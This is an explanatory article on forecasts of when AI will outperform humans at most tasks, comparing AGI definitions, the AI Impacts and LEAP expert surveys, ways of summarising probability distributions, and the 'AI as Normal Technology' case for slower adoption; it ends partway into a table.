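# When will AI outperform humans at most tasks? Forecasts, public claims and the dispute over timing

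## What it means to put a date on AI outperforming humans

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though different groups define it differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) identifies 19 surveys on when AGI will arrive, the earliest from 1972. The research project AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions by 2018.

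The forecast dates differ by decades. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team in the world would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed the work down. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, found an even chance of machines being able to do every human occupation by 2116. For a very similar question about tasks, the date was 2047.

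Those two forecasts were made three years apart, and AI changed a lot in between. But forecasts also differ among people looking at the same systems in the same month. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the 2027 date, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond any human expert, in 2027. Erdil thinks full automation is as likely as not by 2040. These dates are for different things, so they can't be compared directly. But both men also estimated the chance that an explosive acceleration will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil says around 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Their estimates differ because they disagree about whether AI can keep speeding up AI research on a fixed stock of computer chips. Patel had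 expected a debate, but the two agreed on much more than he expected.

Forecasters who disagree about timing often agree that AI will at some point outperform humans at most tasks. Even an excellent argument that this will happen can be useless for predicting when. For example, if the brain is a physical system and engineers can eventually match whatever it does, that is no reason to expect them to do so in 2027 rather than 2090. Individual forecasters also change their dates a great deal while still expecting it to happen. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes an earlier conversation in which Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform the economy, and even then the dispute "isn't about if AGI will arrive". Some researchers, however, think there is a real chance that AI will never outperform humans at most tasks.

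### The blanks in a short definition

To check the claim that "AI will outperform humans by 2030," you would need to know which tasks it covers, whose performance sets the standard, how much the AI may cost, whether the AI must be in use or merely possible, and how sure the speaker is.

The best-known definition of AGI leaves much unspecified. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could mean most tasks, most hours worked or most wages paid. If AI masters highly paid office work first, it will outperform humans at the work that earns half of all wages well before it does so at the work that takes up half of all hours. The definition does not exclude physical work, so nursing and plumbing presumably count. "Humans" might mean the average worker, the best specialist,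 or a specialist who also has AI tools. The definition also doesn't mention cost, so a system that drafts a better contract than a lawyer would count as outperforming the lawyer even at ten times the lawyer's fee.

The term "economically valuable" also poses a problem. Once machines do a kind of work cheaply, its price falls sharply and people move to other work. Unless a definition fixes a base year, it can become harder to meet as the AI improves.

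OpenAI's charter gives no date for AGI and calls the timeline uncertain. But OpenAI also promises in it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first, and suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. This trigger sets a probability and a deadline, though the charter barely specifies what would count as success.

For some years, the vague definition of AGI had commercial consequences. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes an agreement under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison cites a December 2024 press report that the companies had agreed to define AGI as systems able to earn OpenAI's earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion. Auditors can check a profit figure, but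 it measures business performance, and a company could reach it with systems that do a few things very well. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* made the remaining payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to be the end of the clause.

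OpenAI's wording has also changed. Its *About* page describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, keeps AGI in the company's mission but does not define it. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. When one asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, found that three OpenAI executives each gave a different answer about how close the company was to AGI. It also set out four incompatible definitions, based on economic value, efficiency of learning, a profile of cognitive abilities, and acceleration of research, and Brockman's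 claim may be true under only one of them.

Zhang and colleagues wrote a more precise definition for a survey they ran in 2019. The most fully specified definition so far is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on LEAP, a standing panel of experts and forecasters.

| | OpenAI charter, 2018 | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 survey | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel |
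|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | "most economically valuable work" | more than 90% of economically relevant tasks | at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Human standard | "humans" | the median person paid to do the task | the 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance |
| Cost | not stated | not stated | at most five times the cost of human labour |
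| Availability | not stated | machines are able to do it | commercially available |
| Even odds by | no forecast | 2060 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The 2060 and 2050 dates in the bottom row are therefore answers to different questions, and they can't show on their own how far opinion moved between 2019 and 2026. The later definition sets a higher human standard and a cost limit, which should make its date later, but it also leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier. Its wording is also inconsistent. A footnote to the institute's article refers to beating "the top human performance", which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile, since 10,000 people in an occupation of 100,000 work above that level.

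The researcher survey asked about "every task". The blogger thezvi pointed out in *AI Impacts Survey* that this is very different from many or most tasks, and that it includes physical tasks as well as intellectual ones.

### Possible in a laboratory, or in use

AI may be able to do a task decades before anyone adopts it for that task. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to think about feasibility, and for individual tasks they defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to. A milestone of this kind can be reached without any product, customer or lost job. The LEAP definition is stricter because it requires a system on the market, but it does not require anybody to buy it.

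Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and institutions after it becomes feasible. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no milestone a company might reach in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Someone can accept this and still think the milestone is close, for example by forecasting feasibility in 2028 and adoption in the typical office in 2045.

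If few firms have handed a job over to AI, the firms may be slow or the AI may be unable to do the job, and employment figures alone are not enough to determine which. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, leans towards the second explanation for today's systems. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but thinks the claim that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work is totally wrong, because current models lack basic abilities to learn.

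### One forecast, four headlines

A careful forecaster does not pick a year. They spread probability over many years, and the single date that reaches the public is a summary of that spread. Here is an invented forecast for some well-defined milestone:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 12% | 32% |
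| 2029 | 10% | 42% |
| 2030 | 9% | 51% |
| Later or never | 49% | |

The modal year is the single most likely one, which here is 2027, assuming that the last 49% is spread thinly enough that no later year gets more than 15%. The median year is the one by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Here it is 2030, when the right-hand column passes 50%. Both summaries are correct, but the median is three years later because the chances peak early and then trail off over a very long tail.

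An honest journalist could write any of these:

- AI most likely to overtake humans in 2027, says forecaster
- Even odds that AI overtakes humans by 2030
- Forecaster sees 80% chance that AI will not overtake humans by end of 2027
- Almost even chance that AI overtakes humans only after 2030, if ever

The forecaster's one-in-five chance by the end of 2027 gives little support to either worrying about next year, as a reader of the first headline reasonably might, or dismissing the whole thing as hype, as a reader of the third might. A newspaper that reports the mode one year and the median the next will announce a three-year delay even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. The AI Futures Project complains of several articles that made this kind of comparison in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

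Dates can also move simply because time passes. If 2026 ends without the milestone, the forecaster removes the 5% assigned to that year and rescales the remaining 95% to total 100%. The chance of arrival during 2027 rises to almost 16%, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 falls to about 48%, so the median moves past 2030.

If a forecaster gives any probability to "never", there is no average year of arrival to calculate. There can still be a median, but it depends on whether the forecaster includes "never". If 20 of the 49 points in the last row stand for "never", that leaves 80 points in which the milestone arrives, and half of those have accumulated by 2029. This forecaster can therefore truthfully say "2030" or "2029, if it happens at all".

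Zhang and colleagues give another reason to prefer a full curve to a single date. If someone says an event will probably happen by 7 July and it happens on 14 July, a strict scorer marks the forecast wrong even though it was close. A curve gives a probability for every date, so a scorer can give it credit for the near miss.

### Three gaps

Two forecasters may simply disagree, but finding out requires asking them the same question, as the LEAP panel does. Its experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, and its superforecasters gave 2047. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records of predicting events, mostly geopolitical ones, in scored contests. Much of the evidence forecasters argue over comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) asked people to predict scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven machine-learning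 research problems.

The public wording of a forecast can also leave out parts of it. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if there is no slowdown. The episode's title says that "we could be 12 months away", which keeps the deadline but drops the probability and the condition. Other public claims give no probability to begin with. In *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, Mehta (2026) reports Musk's claim that AI could outperform humans in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028, where "could" is consistent with either a 5% or a 95% chance.

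Professional forecasters can also misstate what a forecast measures. An early LEAP question asked panelists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world best matched a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%. The report first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, but an expected share of votes is different from a probability. If everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, there would be no chance of a majority choosing it. According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute later corrected the wording.

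The panel's 2050 date has also been repeated without its condition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, a median year of 2050. A single person holding both views would put only a 40% chance on agreement by 2050 and would not reach 50% until the later 2050s. This calculation is rough, because the two medians may come from different people. The heading in the institute's own article shortens the result to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", and a Korean blogger, Lee (2026), repeats the 2050 date without the condition in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

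Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people, especially superforecasters, had expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress. Such comparisons need claims that can be judged right or wrong. Lee's post discusses a claim that can't be, from the State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions. The report judged two of last year's ten predictions right, five partly right and three wrong. The last of its new predictions reads, in full, "AGI 2027". The report gives no definition, so whoever grades the prediction will have to choose one afterwards, already knowing what the AI of 2027 can do.

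## Surveys of researchers: the same people, two dates 69 years apart

AI Impacts collects forecasts with written definitions, unlike the State of AI Report's undefined "AGI 2027". Katja Grace has led its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016, putting almost identical questions to people who publish AI research. The answers still depend heavily on wording. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked in two ways when machines would outperform humans at everything. Researchers asked about tasks gave a 50% chance by 2047, while those asked about occupations gave a 50% chance by 2116.

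The first milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second is full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

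| Wave | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI (tasks) | Even odds of FAOL (occupations) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The tasks date moved by one year from 2016 to 2022 and by thirteen years from 2022 to 2023. Over the same periods, the occupations date moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. The 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. If HLMI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that will be only weak evidence against their forecast, because they gave that outcome a 90% chance.

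The 2023 survey came eleven months after the launch of ChatGPT, and the drop since 2022 is too large to be sampling noise. The same researchers' forecasts for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved an average of one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The events of that year seem to have taken decades off the distant dates but had little effect on the nearer ones, where researchers know more about what is missing.

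Results from the 2024 wave are harder to find. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, published in October 2025, Grace described them as "coming soon!", and a reader has since replied with a reminder. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of the field, still treats the 2023 wave as the latest large survey of experts. So anyone who cites AI Impacts for researchers' current views is probably citing answers from October 2023.

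### Who gets the survey, and what they see

For the 2023 wave, AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before at one of six leading venues, five conferences and a journal. The earlier waves had covered only two of the conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The team found email addresses for 92% of the names and wrote to all of them. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) replied. In a small trial beforehand, the team had offered $50 to half the recipients and nothing to the rest. The group offered money replied much more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone.

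The survey randomly assigned each researcher only some of the questions, and the results are based on 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations. The two dates therefore come from random samples of the same population, and the gap between them doesn't mean that any individual researcher contradicted themselves. The gap also can't come from one group being more optimistic by temperament, because random groups of this size should hold much the same opinions.

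The survey also asks for forecasts in two ways. Half of the respondents get fixed probabilities and are asked in how many years a milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half get fixed years and are asked how likely the milestone is within 10 years, 20 years, and 40 or 50 years. The fixed-years group has given later forecasts in every wave, although a person with a settled forecast would produce the same curve either way. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in roughly 2040, and the fixed-years group put it 34 years away, in roughly 2057. The team doesn't know which form is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight, which produces the combined forecast of 2047.

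One reason for the difference may be that the fixed-years form offers 10 years as its first option, which makes people vividly consider whether this will really happen within a decade. Another may be that people asked for a 50% year choose a round number like 20. Even when the question is only about tasks, its form can move the best-known date in the field by 17 years. The fall since 2022 still holds, at least for tasks, because even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the previous wave's blended 37 years.

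### How thousands of answers become one date

Each respondent supplies three points, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The team then fits a smooth curve to them using the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero, rise to a hump and trail off in a long right-hand tail. Two numbers fix the shape of such a curve, so it usually can't pass through all three points exactly, and the software picks the curve with the smallest squared error.

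Let Fᵢ(t) stand for the probability that respondent i's curve gives to the milestone arriving within t years. The curve for the whole group of n respondents is the plain average:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

Averaging the respondents' probabilities, rather than their years, stops a few extreme answers from swamping everyone else's. Some people wrote "never" or "infinity", which the team entered as 100 million years. As a result, the mean raw answer for when FAOL reaches a 50% chance is about 784,000 years.

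Averaging researchers' answers can produce a date of even odds that none of them would give. If one researcher gives a 95% chance by 2100 and another gives 5%, the average is 50%, so 2100 becomes the pair's date of even odds. Something close to this happens with occupations. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and found that the FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. The 2116 date falls where the two groups balance. Under the same method, the FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because the doubters keep the average down. Answers about tasks also vary widely, but they never split into two clusters.

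Adamczewski also tested whether the gamma curves distort the results. Some fit individual answers poorly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. Replacing the gamma curves with ones that match every answer exactly barely changed the combined result, but taking the median respondent instead of the average changed it a lot. With the two questions pooled, the median method gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, so the answer can also shift by decades depending on which method the analyst prefers.

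### Every task, but not every job?

The two milestones should arrive at about the same time. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do all of a surgeon's job, including less obvious tasks like deciding what to do next. If anything, the milestone for occupations should come first, because "every task" also includes things that nobody does for a living. Grace and colleagues also note how close the two questions are, and write that they do not know what explains the gap.

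The raw answers rule out one explanation, which is that the averaging produced it. These are the median responses in 2023, before anyone fitted a curve, as Adamczewski tabulates them:

| What respondents gave | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
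| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The gap appears in both forms of the question. It is most striking in the last row, where the occupations group was asked about a period ten years longer, yet gave a fifth of the probability that the other group did.

Grace and colleagues list several differences between the questions that might explain the gap in answers. Only the tasks question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the occupations group may have been allowing for wars and bans. But they would have to think such disruption very likely. In the last row of the table, machines have a 50% chance of doing everything within 40 years if science is undisturbed, but only a 10% chance within 50 years overall. Both can be true only if the chance of a major disruption is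 at least 80%. This estimate is rough because it treats two medians as one person's beliefs. Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but the typical one probably isn't.

A second possibility is that "occupation" makes people think of physical work, while "task" makes them think of work done on a computer. That would fit the state of robotics in 2023, but it doesn't fit very well with respondents' answers when asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Most did not name a manual trade. The largest category of answers was computing and mathematics, with 91, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare had 56, management 49, and the arts, media and sport 39.

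The third possible explanation for the gap is the questions that came first. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would take especially long to automate. Someone who has just thought of the hardest case will naturally give a later date for the whole set. The tasks group got no such prompting. This probably explains part of the gap. If so, it is not obvious which group gave the better answer, because forecasters ought to think of hard cases before making a prediction about every task or occupation.

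But it may not be the full explanation. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice charity, reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance of AI being able to do the job of an AI researcher by 2033. The median respondent on tasks gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by the same year. These estimates are inconsistent, because machines that could do every task could also do an AI researcher's job. The prompt about the last job to go can't have caused the discrepancy, because it comes after the AI researcher question. The job also needs little manual skill, so that is unlikely to be the cause either. The word "occupation" seems to lower people's estimates even when the question is about only one occupation.

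Why it would do so is less clear. The best remaining explanation is that people take "automate an occupation" to mean that employers actually replace the workers, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. Grace and colleagues suspected this from their trial interviews. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which is about how to read such forecasts, makes the same mistake when it says that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question asks only about feasibility. If specialists can misread the question, some of the 774 respondents probably did too while answering the survey.

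AI Impacts could run a better test for little money. It could give the no-disruption instruction to both groups, ask half of the tasks group about the four jobs first, and ask a third group both questions on one page. If people who see the questions side by side give the same date for both, most of the gap is a misunderstanding. If they still give dates decades apart, they must think that a job contains something that no list of tasks captures.

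The 2023 survey also contains a third estimate, which Grace and colleagues derived indirectly. They asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance in their own area AI had covered since they started working in it. If an area had started from nothing and AI had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, the rest would take another fifteen at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This gives some support to the earlier date, but less than it seems to, because "every task" depends on the slowest area, which a median doesn't measure. On the other hand, the projection assumes a constant pace, and 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, while 17% thought it had been slower.

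### Quoting one of the two dates

The tasks date gets nearly all the attention. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cite the 2023 survey, and seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the tasks date, and one gave both. A reader who learns from one of the six that experts expect human-level AI by 2047 won't learn from it that the survey also gave 2116 for occupations.

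80,000 Hours describes HLMI as AI that does every task "better or more cheaply" than humans, but the survey's definition uses "and" instead of "or". With "or", a machine that did every task badly but at a very low price would qualify.

Adamczewski proposes pooling the answers to the two questions and quoting a range, so the headline would be that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. A decent objection is that if the occupations group misread its question, half of the pool consists of answers to something else, which make the result worse. Adamczewski replies that the survey team already pools answers from fixed-year and fixed-probability questions, which also disagree, and that leaving the dates separate lets everyone pick the one they like. The second point is hard to deny given what the seven articles did. But the two questions should have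 had the same answer, so a 55-year range mainly shows how unsettled these opinions are, and anyone who quotes it should also give the two original dates. In one sentence, a writer could say that AI researchers in 2023 gave even odds of full automation being feasible by 2047 or by 2116, depending on whether the question was about tasks or jobs.

On the occupations question, hardly any experts hold the average view, and their answers fall into the two camps. Press coverage of such studies typically refers to an average expert anyway, as in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Even on the tasks question, the middle 70% of answers for when the chance would reach 50% ranged from 7 to 50 years. Respondents may not realise how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when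 HLMI would exist, 44% answered "not much" and 10% answered "a lot".

### The 85% who did not reply

The most common complaint about Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) is its response rate. One reader argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. This suspicion is reasonable because AI Impacts has known ties to people who worry about AI causing human extinction.

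Grace has answered it at length. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people quit when they came to the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or something similarly bad as everyone else, 5%. Only about 10% had a particular interest in the subject. The 15% response rate is also higher than the rate of around 10% implied for a mailing of this size by an analysis of 199 surveys that AI Impacts cites.

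These are good replies to a complaint about extinction, but most of them don't apply to dates. Someone with no view about extinction could still skip the survey because they find long-range forecasting silly. Such people presumably expect HLMI later, or refuse to guess. In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part, but only twelve out of tens of thousands used it, which is too few to learn from.

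AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports two differences in participation that bear more directly on dates. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to take part as the average invitee, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so more replies from them would make the forecast date slightly earlier. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part, so the results lean towards junior researchers.

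Bias of this kind could make both dates wrong, but it can't explain why they differ, because the questions were assigned at random after people had decided to take part. The framing effects are a better reason to discount the survey, and Grace concedes most of this argument, writing that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". The defence is that policy has to rest on somebody's guess about the future, and that many fairly well-informed guesses are better than the unspoken guess of whoever is in charge. This is fair, but it supports using the survey as evidence that researchers take early arrival seriously, not treating 2047 as a measurement.

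### Easier targets, stricter targets

A much easier definition of human-level AI hardly changed the date researchers gave. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, machines had to beat only the median person paid to do a task, on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and respondents gave even odds by 2060. The 2022 AI Impacts respondents gave the same year for all tasks, and the 2016 respondents gave 2061, although the last tenth presumably contains the hardest tasks. Most likely, people have a rough idea of when "human-level AI" will arrive and give that date whatever the definition, unless a word like "occupation" makes them think of something else.

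Surveys can also define the same label differently. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for HLMI from an earlier forecasting survey, where HLMI means AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That definition excludes physical work and doesn't mention cost. The respondents had also chosen to enter a forecasting exercise about AI, so their 2030 is hardly comparable with AI Impacts' 2047.

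The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI more carefully. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked experts and superforecasters about AGI, defined as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work. The median forecaster in each group thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

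The experts' forecast of 25% by 2039 is conditional. Multiplying by 80% removes the condition and gives roughly 20%, which can be compared with AI Impacts. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published curves, the 2023 respondents reached 20% in 2031 for tasks and in 2051 for occupations, so the panel's date falls between the two. But the panel's question leaves out physical work and requires a commercial product, and the panel answered two and a half years later. Any of these differences could have moved the date, and they don't all push in the same direction, so the panel's middle date can't be taken as the true expert view.

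The question asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, so a forecaster has to predict both the technology and the opinions of the other forecasters. Someone who thinks that AGI will exist in 2040 but that experts will argue about it until 2045 should answer 2045. This wording makes the question possible to grade, unlike most forecasts of AGI, but it probably pushes the date later.

LEAP's advantage over the AI Impacts surveys is that it questions the same people repeatedly. AI Impacts draws a fresh sample for every wave, so it has to check each time that the answers haven't changed just because different people responded. The Forecasting Research Institute followed 264 experts and superforecasters from LEAP's first wave in the summer of 2025 to its eighth. Over those nine months, their expectations for AI's impact by 2040 rose by 0.20 points among the experts and 0.39 among the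 superforecasters, on a ten-level scale on which credit cards are at 7 and electricity is at 8. If LEAP repeats its AGI question, the answers will show whether the same people have changed their dates.

The wording of questions still affects the panel survey's results, though. In the early question about how the panel would vote in 2030, panelists forecast the share of votes that scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress would each receive. A critic argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that even the slowest scenario was "extremely aggressive". If that is right, panelists who expected even less progress had no lower scenario to give votes to, and the results would make the panel look more bullish than it was.

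### Whose opinion is it?

Changing the respondents can matter as much as changing the question. The 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed its participants, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. People who devote their careers to preventing an AI catastrophe often do so partly because they expect powerful AI soon. A survey of them therefore can't provide independent support for short timelines, though they may well be right and have certainly thought about the question more than most people. The survey also used a threshold of 90% where AI Impacts used "every", so the two surveys differ in wording, year and respondents.

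A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers about their field, including whether its prominent voices represent it. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the team's description of those voices as a mixture of company leaders, enthusiasts and "self-proclaimed 'experts'". The team argues that "distance lends enchantment", and that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain than the public debate suggests. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam presents the same survey as evidence that most of the field does not share the fears of its most famous doomsayers.

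The complaint about AI Impacts' response rate applies even more to this survey. Grace points out that it had a response rate of 4% and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Grace is defending a competing survey, but 4% is still much lower than AI Impacts' 15%. The claim about uncertainty fits the AI Impacts data well, since the answers ranged from 7 years to 50. Showing that people further from the technology are more certain would require asking them and people closer to it the same question, which neither a survey of researchers nor a list of quotations from chief executives does.

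## AI as Normal Technology and other arguments for later dates

The most influential written case for later dates is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Although they call AI "normal", they expect it to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They think AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but that each new capability takes a long time to change how people work.

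### From a method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build it into products, people start using the products, and firms and laws eventually change to suit them. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* like the essay, use programming as an example. Language models are the method and an AI code editor is the product. Early adoption means individuals making simple apps, and the later adaptation is "extreme personalization".

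A new method can arrive suddenly, but turning it into a product may be slow. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop. Better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. This took over two decades because a car can't crash millions of times while it learns, the way a chess program can lose millions of games.

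Tacit knowledge, which people in an organisation have but have never written down, also slows progress. A model can't learn it from text, so developers may have to repeat the learning loop in every industry, and sometimes in every firm. Privacy rules limit how much data they can pool. To make new discoveries about medicines or economic policy, AI would also need experiments on people, which societies restrict for good reasons.

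Even a finished product can fail outside the laboratory. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques, largely because complex models are hard to test for safety.

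When a new technology is adopted, institutions are often the slowest to change. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also required training and managing workers differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is following the same pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Even if AI had doubled what people produced in those hours, total output would have risen by at most 3.5%. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

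"AI as Normal Technology" explains well why AI's effects lag behind its capabilities, but only its points about learning and testing can change forecasts of feasibility, such as those in the AI Impacts surveys. If AI has to work inside real firms to gain the knowledge it lacks, slow adoption delays the capability as well as its effects.

People also dispute whether adoption is slow. A speaker on *AI in 2040*, a podcast from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, thinks that diffusion is "going extraordinarily fast" and that the expected roadblocks haven't appeared. Rob Wiblin offers some support for this in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in July 2026. He reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown at an annualised rate of 700% over the previous six months, and that the industry was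 taking in more than $50 billion a year. Revenue is better evidence of adoption than the number of users, since firms don't usually keep paying for tools that nobody uses. But it doesn't show that firms have reorganised, and factory owners also bought electric motors long before they redesigned their factories. As recently as November 2026, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to historians published in the newsletter How to Think About Technology, described people as adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

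### What the two sides agreed on

Two weeks before the essay came out, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build superintelligence. Readers treated the two as opposites. At a workshop in July 2025, participants including Kapoor and one of the scenario's authors spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then helped both sets of authors write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025.

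Much of the text depends on the term "strong AGI". The authors use it for AI that learns, adapts, works autonomously and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They agree on five points about the future and explain where they part on each:

| Both sides agree | Narayanan and Kapoor add | The AI 2027 authors add |
|---|---|---|
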